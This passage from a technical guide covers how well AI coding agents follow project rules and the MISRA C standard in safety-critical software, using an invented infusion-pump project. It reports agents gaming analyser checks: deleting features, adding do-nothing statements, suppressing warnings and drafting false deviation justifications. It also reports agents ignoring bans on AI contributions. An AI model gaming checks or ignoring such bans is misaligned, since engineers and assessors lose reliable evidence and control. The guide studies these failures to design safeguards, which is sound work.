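Agents followed testing rules less reliably than implementation rules (49.2% against 63.6%), and this difference held when the researchers left out rules with few applicable commits. Rules about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, averaged 34.0%, but that result rests on 50 rules and did not hold up in the same way. The lower result for testing rules matters to safety projects because so much of their work is verification.

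Copilot's commits complied more often (66.0%) than those of Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%). These rates are not adjusted for differences in the instructions each agent was given, so they are weak evidence about which agent is best. The same file may not work equally well if a team changes agents.

The exact percentages should be read with caution because the median rule applied to only three commits, and 540 rules applied to just one, where the score can only be 0% or 100%. But the split persists among rules with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% of which were followed either always or never, so small numbers alone don't explain it.

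The checking scripts are a bigger problem. One researcher inspected 94 of them and judged 67 (71.3%) correct. The most common mistake was to treat an example as part of the rule. If a naming rule mentioned `air_check` as an illustration, the script might require a function with that name and fail almost every commit. Other scripts report compliance when they find nothing to check, although the researchers filtered out most of those cases. Both errors push a rule's score towards one end of the scale and probably exaggerate the split. The scripts also check whole files, so an agent can fail because of a violation that predates its change.

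Voria and colleagues call the reported non-compliance a minimum, but errors that made scripts too strict could also have inflated it, and the researchers say they cannot calculate the net effect. The split is probably real, and it affects how an assessor should check rules. Suppose the pump project's file contains 20 rules, and the agent never follows seven of them, roughly the share in the study. An assessor who picks three rules at random has about a one-in-four chance of missing all seven, and checking the same three on another hundred commits would not reveal them.

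It is better to check all 20 rules on one or two commits each, because a rule that the agent never follows will fail the first time. A rule that passes needs more checks, since the agent may follow it only sometimes. The team should repeat these checks whenever it changes the model or the harness.

### Default behaviour and the place of a rule

An agent may comply with a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway. Voria and colleagues could not tell when this happened, because they never saw the agents work without the file. Huang and colleagues tried to identify rules that went against the agents' usual behaviour by running tasks with a rule withheld, and they used human judgement where they could not rely on these runs.

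They then tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages and 25 to 35 rules. Per-rule compliance, the share of applicable rules that an agent satisfied, ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%. Every model did worse on rules that went against default behaviour, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, with compliance ranging from 66.1% to 78.6%.

A language model judged about 87% of the results, and its verdicts are not very reliable. A different model rejudged a sample and agreed with the first on 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts, which is only slightly better than chance. The absolute scores may therefore be quite inaccurate. The gap between the two kinds of rule is more convincing, because it also appeared for all 12 models in the results checked by conventional programs, averaging 13 points there.

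A project can borrow this method by giving an agent a few typical tasks without the context file and seeing which rules it breaks. For instance, if the agent often returns early from functions, the single-exit rule will need more than a line of prose. Rules that the agent follows without being told should stay in the build checks, because a new model may behave differently.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a rule's location affects whether an agent follows it. In a separate pilot, they put contradictory rules in two places and recorded which one the agent followed. Rules in the system prompt, the context file and the user's message tied for first, followed by those in tool descriptions and then those in skill descriptions. Anthropic claims that instructions added to the system prompt through Claude Code's output styles carry the most weight, but the pilot showed no general advantage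 for the system prompt. The pilot covered only nine older models and four conflicts over style, and only six of the models individually showed this exact ranking.

The tie matters more to a safety project than the order, because an agent might break a rule in the context file if an engineer asks for an early return "just this once". Where a rule is placed seems to matter less when no instructions conflict. Compliance in the main test was 79.1% for rules in context files and 73.6% for rules in system prompts, but the two places held different rules, so the comparison isn't fair. Anthropic advises keeping a context file under 200 lines, although *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) detected no difference in adherence by file length or rule position over 1,650 sessions. On this evidence, a team will probably gain more by removing contradictions than by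 moving rules around.

### Rules that require the agent to stop

Many open-source projects have written rules for AI contributions. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 real issues from 49 repositories with such rules. Some rules add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI or running certain checks. Others require the agent to hold back, either by refusing to contribute because the project bans AI or by leaving a step to a person.

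The agents had the whole repository but no reminder of the policy. They opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of the 347 runs where the harness did not load the rule automatically. They sometimes made disclosures and ran checks, largely because of what each agent did by default. No agent refused a task or handed it over.

A company would probably have its harness load its rules at the start of every session, rather than leave them in a file that agents rarely open. Yang and colleagues tested a similar setup by copying the exact rule into the file that the harness loads automatically. In a further test, they let an agent that had broken a rule finish its work, then sent it one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four agents.

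| Rule | Unaided | Rule in the loaded file | Failures corrected after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Hand a step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

Whether loading a rule helps depends on the rule. Loading the disclosure rule helped three of the four agents a good deal. Loading the rule that requires checks made no clear difference to whether agents ran them, and one agent ran them in only 2 of 26 runs with the rule loaded. Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that reminders and quoted rules improved verification, but their results show a clear improvement only after the correction message. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will run its tests because the context file requires it to.

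In the same study, three of the agents disclosed less when given a general reminder to comply with the repository's AI policy than when given a quotation of the rule. Context files that only link to a coding standard may have the same weakness, so writing out the rules that matter is safer.

Agents refused barely more often with the ban loaded. Three never refused, and the fourth refused in 3 of 30 runs. Each agent had only nine or ten usable runs for handing over, too few to conclude much. Even a result of 0 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of up to 11.6%.

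These tasks asked the agent to fix an issue in a project that had banned it from doing so. The same conflict could easily arise in a company's own work. For example, an engineer might ask for a bug fix without remembering that it touches a module from which the team has excluded AI. Newer models have appeared since the test, but there is little sign that a stronger model solves the problem. The strongest of the four tested kept its contribution in all 30 cases where the researchers told it to withdraw.

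Agents don't generally ignore prohibitions. Huang and colleagues found that rules that forbid something or set an upper limit failed 20.8% of the time, slightly less often than rules that require an action or a minimum (23.8%). A ban on contributing probably differs from most of those prohibitions because obeying it leaves the task undone, while they affected how the agent did its task. If this is right, an agent has a fair chance of following a written rule such as "do not allocate memory dynamically" but a poor chance of following "do not change this module".

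Written disclosure can be wrong, since some agents signed their work with the name of another company's model. The harness has access to the name of the model it is running and can record it directly.

When an agent must never break a rule, Anthropic recommends enforcing it outside the model. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as before each tool call, and it can block the call. Managed settings can impose limits that individual engineers cannot override. Yang and colleagues likewise advise projects to enforce bans through a required human review or a check that blocks the merge.

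### Three rules for the pump project

Suppose the pump project's first context file tells the agent to keep functions simple and safe, test safety functions thoroughly, and consult the safety engineer where appropriate before changing a limit. An experienced colleague might understand all three, but nobody could say for certain whether an agent had followed them. They could become:

| Vague rule | Rule in the context file | Enforcement | Left to a person |
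|---|---|---|---|
| Keep functions simple and safe | A function in `src/` has at most one `return`, as its last statement. | Static analyser in the build | Approving any deviation |
| Test safety functions thoroughly | Every requirement number above a function in `src/` appears in the name of a test in `tests/`. For a numeric limit, test the limit and one unit either side. | Script in the build for the names; build server runs the tests | Whether the tests are right and complete |
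| Consult the safety engineer where appropriate | Do not edit `src/limits.h`. If a task needs a new limit, stop and describe the change. | Harness blocks the edit; server requires the safety engineer's approval | The decision on the limit |

The single-exit rule belongs in a build check because a static analyser can decide every case. It is also worth including in the context file, since an agent that has the rule while writing should need fewer corrections. When the check fails, the agent should receive a message that names the rule, because in Yang and colleagues' tests a single message of this kind worked well for rules that add a step. The single-exit rule covers only a small part of "simple and safe". The team can write further rules for other parts, such as function length, but reviewers will have to judge the rest.

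AIR-1 requires the motor to stop for air. Under the testing rule, its tests must cover bubbles one microlitre below the limit, exactly at the limit and one microlitre above it. Only the largest bubble should stop the motor. The build can confirm that a test carries the name AIR-1 and that it passes. The rule does not require a test of a detector fault, so the reviewer still has to notice if that test is missing.

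The agent should refrain from changing limits, so a block prevents such changes and the written rule mainly explains the block to the agent. The block has to cover commands as well as direct edits, because commands can also overwrite files. The server's approval step is needed in case the block fails. An agent that cannot edit `src/limits.h` could still finish its task by defining a second limit in another file, so the reviewer should also look for new constants in the air-detection code.

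## Getting code that meets a safety coding standard

The pump project's context file contains one rule about writing C. A full safety coding standard contains well over a hundred, and many concern details that reviewers easily miss, such as the width of an integer in the middle of a calculation. Projects therefore check most of them with a static analyser. An agent can run the same analyser and fix the violations it finds, so the final code depends on both what the agent first writes and how well it fixes violations.

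### How MISRA C and MISRA C++ work

According to LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025), MISRA C was first published in 1998, and the fields that now use it include the car industry, aerospace, defence, medical devices and industrial automation. MISRA C++ is a separate document, and its 2023 edition has 179 guidelines, according to Sonar's *MISRA C compliance*.

MISRA C puts each guideline into one of three categories. Code must always obey mandatory guidelines. It must obey required guidelines unless the project documents and justifies a deviation. It should normally follow advisory guidelines, but can break them without a formal deviation. MISRA Compliance:2020 sets out how a project claims compliance, and MISRA has made it mandatory for recent editions of MISRA C. MISRA also publishes permits, which are ready-made justifications for common deviations such as direct access to hardware.

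MISRA C also labels each rule as decidable or undecidable. If a rule is decidable, a tool can correctly determine whether any program follows it. AdaCore's *Abstract Interpretation vs Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of rule 2.3, which forbids unused type declarations. Rule 2.2 is undecidable. It forbids dead code, meaning operations that could be removed without changing the program's behavior. To find all dead code, a tool would have to work out every path the program can take, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. A report of no violations is therefore weaker evidence of compliance for an undecidable rule than for a decidable one. Some rules also apply to the whole program, so an agent cannot check them by reading only two files.

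Violation counts can change with the edition of the coding standard and the analyser version, so a project should record both with every count. MISRA C:2025 made 79 changes, most of them editorial. Its four new guidelines include a required rule against reading a member of a union (a memory area that can hold different types) before the program has set it. It also dropped the single-exit requirement, according to Qt's *MISRA in 2026* (2026), so a project that wants this rule now has to adopt it as its own. Qt expects tools to report somewhat differently after a 2026 correction to MISRA C++:2023, although the correction does not change which code complies.

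Parasoft, another analyser vendor, says MISRA C:2025 clarifies the status of AI-generated code, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*. The edition also moved its guidance on automatically generated code to a separate document. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* describes such code as machine-generated and not read or modified by people, and MISRA (2025) uses the term for source code created from executable models. An agent's code fits neither description, because it is generated from a text request and people have to read it during verification. The safest course is to hold it to the same rules as handwritten code, without the permits meant for model-based generators, and to check the edition's exact wording with the assessor.

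### A function that breaks two rules

The pump uses this invented function to calculate a bubble's volume in nanolitres, multiplying the flow rate by the time the bubble took to pass the detector. A time of zero means the detector could not measure the bubble. In that case, the function returns the largest possible volume so that the pump stops.

```c
1  uint32_t bubble_volume_nl(uint16_t flow_ul_s, uint16_t time_ms)
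2  {
3      uint32_t volume_nl;
4      if (time_ms == 0U) {
5          return VOLUME_MAX_NL;
6      }
7      volume_nl = flow_ul_s * time_ms;
8      return volume_nl;
9  }
```

Suppose the project works to the 2012 edition, which still has the single-exit rule. With simplified messages, the analyser would report:

```
air.c:5  Rule 15.5 (advisory)  return before end of function
air.c:7  Rule 10.6 (required)  16-bit product assigned to 32-bit variable
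```

The early return does no harm here, but the multiplication is dangerous. On a processor that calculates in 16 bits, the product of two 16-bit numbers wraps round at 65,536, and C widens the result to 32 bits only afterwards. A bubble that takes 2,000 milliseconds to pass at 300 microlitres per second has a volume of 600,000 nanolitres (600 microlitres), but the function would return 10,176 (about 10 microlitres). With a limit of 500 microlitres, the pump would keep running. A test on an engineer's laptop would pass because the laptop multiplies in 32 bits.

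The corrected version widens one number before multiplying and returns only at the end:

```c
uint32_t bubble_volume_nl(uint16_t flow_ul_s, uint16_t time_ms)
{
    uint32_t volume_nl = VOLUME_MAX_NL;  /* if not measured */
    if (time_ms != 0U) {
        volume_nl = (uint32_t)flow_ul_s * time_ms;
    }
    return volume_nl;
}
```

### How often models break the rules

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) tested five chatbots by requesting C++ code that complies fully with MISRA C++ and implements popular checksum algorithms, which detect whether data changed in transit. Each chatbot wrote one program of 52 to 69 lines, which Umer checked against MISRA C++:2008 with the analyser PC-lint Plus. None of the programs complied fully. DeepSeek's had the fewest violations, 13, but failed to compile. ChatGPT's had 18, Microsoft Copilot's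 25, Gemini's 32 and Meta AI's 67.

These counts exaggerate the differences. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. The most common violation, with 44 of the 155, was an implicit conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, which can occur several times in one line.

Öztop (2026) ran a more careful test at the Middle East Technical University, reported in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*. Six systems, using models available in December 2025, each wrote three programs for each of two tasks, CRC16 and COBS. CRC16 calculates a 16-bit checksum. COBS encodes a block of data so that it contains no zero bytes, and a zero can then mark the end of a packet. COBS is harder because the program must track positions in two memory buffers. Both prompts asked for code that complied fully with MISRA C. Öztop checked the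 programs against the 2012 rules with PC-lint Plus, leaving out violations in the test code.

| System | CRC16: violations per program | CRC16: worked at first try | COBS: violations per program | COBS: worked at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude | 2.3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 3 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
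| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Full compliance is possible on an easy task. Two of Gemini's three CRC16 programs had no violations, and the third had one. On COBS, every system averaged at least one violation per program.

Öztop's results don't establish a trade-off between compliance and working code. Öztop sees one because Claude had the fewest violations on COBS and the most broken programs, but that inference rests on three programs, two of which added extra zeros to the output. On CRC16, Claude had the most violations and all its programs worked. The results do show that a nearly clean analyser report is no evidence that the code works.

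The totals also depend on how much code each tool wrote and which rules apply. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot wrote a COBS decoder that the prompt had not asked for, which gave them more chances to break rules. In a safety project, the decoder would itself be a problem because no requirement calls for it. Of the 132 COBS violations, 68 broke the single-exit rule and would not count under the 2025 edition. Three broke rule 18.1, which forbids pointer arithmetic that leads outside an array. Such an error can corrupt memory, but it adds the same amount to the total as a harmless early return.

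*Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) examines how generated code behaves instead. The researchers, from Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and Volvo, built a pipeline that runs basic checks on generated code before people review it. They compared six models, including GPT-4 and CodeLlama, on four safety-related programming tasks and catalogued the most frequent faults to help reviewers. According to *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026), the pipeline runs functions such as adaptive cruise control in simulation. Simulation could reveal wrong results that a MISRA check would miss. However, the models tested are now several generations old.

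A limited search of work from 2026 found no test of a current coding agent against MISRA C or C++. The nearest result is in *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), which had models write 822 functions that engineers had already written for production code at the car parts supplier AUMOVIO. It counted violations of coding patterns inspired by MISRA and another automotive standard, AUTOSAR. In C, the models averaged 1.22 to 1.80 violations per function, compared with 2.45 for the engineers. The engineers did better in C++, averaging 0.84 violations to the models' 1.25 to 2.88.

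Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that models write safer C. Their checkers search for patterns in the text of one function, so a function scores better if it checks every pointer before using it, as the models' functions usually did. Engineers often left out such a check because the calling code had already made it, and the checker counted that as a violation. The extra checks take up memory and complicate timing analysis. The researchers didn't compile or test the generated functions, and they say their counts do not measure MISRA compliance. Any team that writes its own quick checkers risks the same problem, because a model can score well on the patterns without producing better code.

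### Generate, analyse, repair and test again

All these tests scored code that a model wrote without an analyser's help. In practice, an agent would work in a loop:

1. The agent writes or changes the code.
2. The build server compiles it and runs the analyser, with settings that the agent cannot edit.
3. The harness passes each finding to the agent, with the file, the line and the rule.
4. The agent repairs the code.
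5. The server compiles, analyses and tests again, including any code that calls the changed function.
6. The loop ends when the tests pass and no findings remain. After a fixed number of attempts, an engineer takes over.

Umer's follow-up tests show why the third step should include the offending line. When a prompt contained that line and the analyser's message, each model fixed the violation. Umer then gave the models whole programs and one rule at a time, and asked them to find and fix every violation. For the rule on conversions between signed and unsigned numbers, they fixed only 17 of 44 violations, and DeepSeek fixed none of its five.

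The loop helps even weak models. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) combined compiler messages, a static analyser, a tool that explores execution paths and a store of earlier repairs. On 5,000 C tasks relevant to embedded systems, the share of programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19% for CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023.

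The best evidence on current agents comes from ordinary software. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects, more of them in C++ than in any other language. One rule barred console output from service code. Claude Code worked on each change five times with each of three models. It either had to review the change unaided and fix any problems, or was given a commercial checker's findings, each with a location and a repair goal. The table includes a repair only if the code compiled and kept its feature.

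| Model | Repaired, unaided | Repaired, with findings | Feature removed, unaided | Feature removed, with findings but no deletion check | Feature removed, with findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

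The medium model with a checker's findings did twice as well as the largest model without them, at about a fifth of the cost. A team with a limited budget will probably gain more from a good checker than from a bigger model.

Wynter's company sells the checker, and the comparison favours it. The unaided agents had to find each problem themselves, while the others got its location from a checker that detected all 31 problems. A real analyser will miss some violations. The agents also had no compiler, which may have affected the small model most. The small model appeared to repair 107 of the 125 runs with findings, but only 86 of those repairs compiled and kept the feature.

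Without the checker, agents usually edited the code even in the five changes where Wynter had planted no defect. When they had the checker, it reported nothing to fix in those changes, and they left the code alone. In a safety project, somebody has to verify the code again after each unnecessary edit.

### Repairs that only satisfy the analyser

The removed features in Wynter's table show the loop's main weakness, which is that an agent can clear a finding without fixing the underlying problem. For example, it can delete the file that contains the violation. The largest model did this unaided in 44 of 125 runs, so using a stronger model does not prevent it.

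Umer's examples are smaller but come from MISRA rules. Meta AI's test program calculated a checksum and never used it, which breaks a rule. When asked to fix this, the model made the program return the checksum as its exit value. This removed the warning about that variable, but most systems treat any nonzero exit value as a failure, so the program would now usually appear to fail. Microsoft Copilot added a statement that counts as a use of the variable but does nothing.

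Models sometimes break a task's requirements to clear an analyser's alert. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave three models security alerts while they wrote Python. One alert flagged a network setting that the specification required. The prompt told the models to put the task first, yet they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which broke the programs. An analyser for C can also flag code that the hardware needs, so an agent should be able to report such a conflict to an engineer instead of having to clear every finding.

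Lunghi and colleagues also compared analyser reports with separate security checks. On the benchmark best suited to analysers, analyser feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the separate check showed that security improved significantly in only two. Fewer alerts are therefore poor evidence that an agent's code is getting safer.

Rerunning the tests catches only what they cover. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found model-written changes that passed every test without implementing the fix, typically where nobody had added a test for it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent for Java that accepts its own repair of a warning only if the project builds, the warning is gone, no new warning appears and all tests pass. The agent produced repairs that met these conditions for 96.8% of 1,000 warnings, but only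 86.3% of the warnings were fixed correctly. The difference suggests that the agent accepted an incorrect repair for roughly one warning in ten.

That agent may also suppress a warning that it classifies as a false alarm. Most analysers allow this through a comment in the code, which removes the warning from the report. In one evaluation, the agent classified 91.8% of warnings correctly, which is too low for a safety project to let it suppress warnings on its own.

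An agent could also ask for a deviation that it doesn't need. For line 7 of the bubble function, it might give the plausible but false justification that 16 bits are enough because flow rates are low. There seem to be no measurements of how often agents do this, but an agent can draft a justification in seconds that an engineer then has to investigate. Before approving a deviation, the engineer should ask why the code cannot comply. In this case, a one-word cast would have made line 7 comply.

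For the bubble function, each of these shortcuts would leave a clean or closed report:

| What the agent does | Effect | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Declares `volume_nl` as 16 bits wide | The volume now wraps round on every processor | A test with a volume above 65,535 nanolitres |
| Removes the early return and starts `volume_nl` at zero | A failed measurement now looks like no air | A test with a time of zero |
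| Adds a suppression comment | The code is unchanged and the warning is gone | A build script that rejects any suppression without an approved deviation number |
| Requests a deviation | The dangerous line stays, with a justification | An engineer who checks the stated flow rates |
| Deletes the function and its call | The pump no longer measures bubbles | A test of the whole air alarm, and the trace link from the requirement |

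The team should write the two boundary tests from the requirement before the agent starts its repair. If the agent writes them afterwards, it may take its own output as the expected result.

### Toyota's MISRA Copilot

Woven by Toyota, the car maker's software company, has applied the loop to MISRA violations in driver-assistance code. *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future*, by Koide, Mochimaru and Sawai, describes how the company and Microsoft built the tool. In early experiments, a single general-purpose model resolved about half the violations. The team then gave the tool a database of past fixes to search for similar cases, and divided the work among three agents. The first proposes a fix, and the second evaluates its structure and readability. The third checks the fix against the MISRA rules, gives reasons and assigns a confidence score.

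The tool submits each proposed change as a merge request, and the change goes in only if an engineer accepts it.

In the company's own proof of concept, the tool resolved 81.5% of violations, and 97.1% of the code it generated was syntactically correct. Koide and colleagues don't report how many violations there were, how many proposals engineers accepted, or any tests of whether the corrected code still behaved as before. The 81.5% could therefore include repairs like those in the table above. The confidence scores would be more useful if the company had compared them with engineers' decisions.

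Reviewers could also have a lot of work. At one violation per 20 lines, which Koide and colleagues call a modest rate, a 100,000-line module has 5,000 violations. If the tool resolved 81.5% of them, engineers would have 4,075 fixes to review and 925 violations to repair by hand. It would make sense to group the proposed fixes by rule, so that an engineer can judge similar ones together and spend more time on those that alter calculations or control flow.

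### Static analysers and language models as reviewers

An agent can also look for violations by reading the code. An article by the head of technical marketing at AdaCore, which sells static analysers, argues that a language model should not replace an analyser for this. He found a model's results "good and fairly complete" on a program of about 1,000 lines, but expects them to break down on a million lines. He also says that models are weak at problems that span several files, that their answers vary, and that checking 200,000 lines with a model after every change would cost too much. An analyser takes minutes to tens of minutes, and a project can qualify it.

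The arguments about repeatability and qualification are strong, and they don't depend on AdaCore's trial. The claims about size are weaker, because the article gives no counts from its one trial and its estimate that models do best with files of about 3,000 lines comes from the models' own answers. Costs and context lengths also change quickly, so a team should measure both on its own code.

The comparison also depends on whether the analyser is sound, meaning that it never misses a violation of the property it checks. This guarantee is close to formal proof, and a language model cannot offer it. For an undecidable rule, a sound analyser reports every case it cannot rule out, so engineers have to examine false alarms. Many analysers are not sound. According to AdaCore's article, they take shortcuts on large programs to save time and may miss real problems. A team should ask its vendor which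 undecidable rules the tool checks soundly, and treat an empty report on the others as incomplete evidence.

Analysers also find only what somebody has encoded as a rule. In Wynter's study, nine free tools on their standard settings together detected 8 of the 31 planted defects. Lunghi and colleagues found that two analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on one benchmark. A model can sometimes notice what a standard rule set omits. Working unaided in Wynter's study, Claude Fable 5.1 removed the defects in 80% of runs, but in many of those runs it removed the feature as well.

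AdaCore recommends running the analyser on every change, having a model explain the findings and suggest fixes, and leaving the decision to a developer. At intervals, the model can review parts of the program for problems that analysers handle poorly, such as breaches of the architecture. For a project that has to show MISRA compliance, the work could be divided like this:

| Kind of guideline | Evidence of compliance | Use of a language model |
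|---|---|---|
| Decidable rule | The analyser's report | Suggesting repairs |
| Undecidable rule, sound check | The analyser's report, with an engineer's decision on each possible violation | Explaining how a violation might arise |
| Undecidable rule, other check | The analyser's report plus review or further tests | Looking for cases that the analyser missed |
| Guideline that depends on design documents | An engineer's review | Pointing out passages that may conflict |

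If the model finds a violation that the analyser missed, the team should first find out why. The analyser may have the wrong settings, or the rule may need a custom check, which would catch the same mistake in every later change.

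## Keeping to the rules over long sessions and large builds

Most of the tests in the earlier sections gave an agent one task and stopped when it finished. A safety-critical project can run for years, and its rules apply to every change. Several newer tests, all using ordinary rather than safety-critical software, check whether agents keep following rules over a series of requests or as a program grows.

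### How compliance changes over ten turns

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 projects, mostly websites, applications and data analysis. Each project has five to ten turns, where a turn is one message from the user and all the work the agent does in response. The first message asks for a bare skeleton, and later messages ask the agent to add or change features.

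The agent also gets a context file with up to eight rules, and each message can add or replace up to two. A rule stays in force until a message replaces it. On average 13 rules apply in a turn, which makes about 91 checks per project, counting each rule once for every turn where it applies. A project with seven turns can have at most 22 different rules.

The table shows six of the models, all running in Claude Code.

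| Model | Per-rule compliance, turns 1–2 | Turns 9–10 | Average | Full compliance, turns 1–2 | Turns 9–10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 80.4% | 27.6% | 2.6% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 19.0% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6% | 67.7% | 74.7% | 14.5% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 71.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 11.1% |
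| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 64.7% | 4.5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 50.5% | 60.6% | 4.0% | 0% | 1.1% |

Every model followed a smaller share of the rules as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell by about 6 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 23. Gemini had the most fully compliant turns at the start, so a team that compared the two models over a couple of requests could easily have picked the worse one for long work. Only the longer projects reach turns 9 and 10, so part of the drop may come from comparing different sets of projects.

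The absolute scores are probably lower than they would be in a real project. The researchers had a model choose rules that an agent was likely to break unless told to follow them, and some of their examples are odd, such as requiring exactly four comment lines in every file. Scoring errors could also lower the scores. The automatic scoring agreed with people on about 92% of a sample of rule checks, which is good for a single rule, but errors add up over a whole turn. If the scoring wrongly failed 4% of the rules that an agent had met, about 41% of perfect turns with 13 rules would be marked as imperfect.

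The kinds of rules that agents broke matter more for a safety project. Agents nearly always followed rules about a file's encoding or location. They did much worse with rules about exact quantities, consistent names and style across the whole project, and the order of steps. DO-178C's transition criteria are rules about the order of steps.

Working software was a poor guide to compliance. With Claude Opus 4.6, 98% of the finished projects ran and 90.2% of the requested functions worked, yet the agent followed every rule in fewer than 10% of turns. Compliance also varied with the harness. GLM-5.2's rate of full compliance was 12.7% in Claude Code but 6.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, so a model's result in one harness may not hold in another.

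### From most rules to every rule

An agent that follows each rule about 80% of the time may rarely follow all of them at once. If it follows each rule with probability *p*, and failures are independent, it follows all *n* rules with probability *p*ⁿ. Under that assumption, Claude Opus 4.6, with a per-rule score of 78.6%, would follow all 13 rules about 4% of the time (0.786¹³ ≈ 0.044).

The model actually reached 8.7%, about twice as much, so its failures probably cluster in certain turns. An agent that misunderstands a request may break six rules in one turn and none in an easy one. A modest difference between turns could produce the gap. If per-rule compliance were 87% in half the turns and 70.2% in the other half, the average would still be 78.6%, but full compliance would be 8.7%.

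Variation in the number of rules per turn raises the expected rate of full compliance. If eight rules apply in half the turns and 18 in the other half, the average is still 13. At 78.6% compliance per rule, the agent would comply fully in 14.6% of the turns with eight rules and 1.3% of those with 18, or about 8% overall. Differences between individual rules lower the rate. Voria and colleagues found many rules that agents never follow, and one such rule prevents full compliance in every turn it applies to.

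The growing list of rules also explains much of the steep fall in full compliance. An agent that followed each rule 82.4% of the time throughout, the early figure for Claude Opus 4.6, would comply fully in 14% of turns with ten rules in force and in 2% with 20. The observed fall was from 19% to 2.3%. An assessor who sees full compliance drop sharply late in a project should therefore check how many rules were in force before concluding that the agent had become less careful. Per-rule compliance is a better measure of how careful the agent was.

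The next table shows full compliance for other values, assuming independent failures.

| Per-rule compliance | 13 rules | 30 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 4% | 0.1% | Practically 0% |
| 95% | 51% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 88% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A safety coding standard has more than 100 guidelines, although only some of them apply to any one change. Clustering would raise these figures somewhat. Even so, an agent would have to follow each rule about 99.9% of the time before a team could expect most of its larger changes to be clean without a separate check, and none of the 11 models came near that rate.

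Claude Opus 4.6 was new in February 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the percentages are probably out of date for a team that uses the newest agents. The test also included no OpenAI models, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

### Why time horizons do not measure adherence

Discussions of long tasks often cite the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. METR records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

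An agent's horizon is based on whether it completes tasks, so a horizon of many hours doesn't show that it can work under a safety standard for that long. An agent that got the air detector working but broke the single-exit rule in four places and never ran the static analyser would count as a success if the result passed the scoring. METR has also found models cheating in its tests.

The hours are also human working time, not the time an agent spends in a session. Both thresholds are far below what a safety project needs. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks of a certain length would complete ten in a row only about 11% of the time, again assuming failures are independent. A longer horizon means an agent can attempt more, so a team should expect to have more work to check.

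### Rules that lapse within a single task

Agents can also break rules before the user sends a second message. McMillan, whose study found no effect of a context file's length, tested a simple rule that every function the agent wrote or changed must begin with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without the rule, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With the rule in the context file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to roughly two-thirds of functions.

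Each additional function in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of compliance (the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying). At that rate, 80% compliance would fall to 69% after ten more functions and 56% after 20.

The decline was less smooth in real sessions and varied by task. Compliance did not decline overall when the agent added a login system. The odds of compliance fell by 4.5% with each function when it reorganised an existing sidebar, and by 17% when it built an analytics page. The decline also varied by file type. On the analytics page, compliance in component files (the reusable parts of a page) fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, but stayed high throughout in files that define pages and layouts.

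In about two-thirds of the sessions with the rule, the agent left out the comment at least once, and the first omission typically came at the fourth function. The agent still added the comment to 55% of the remaining functions. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a whole file follows the rule just because its first few functions do.

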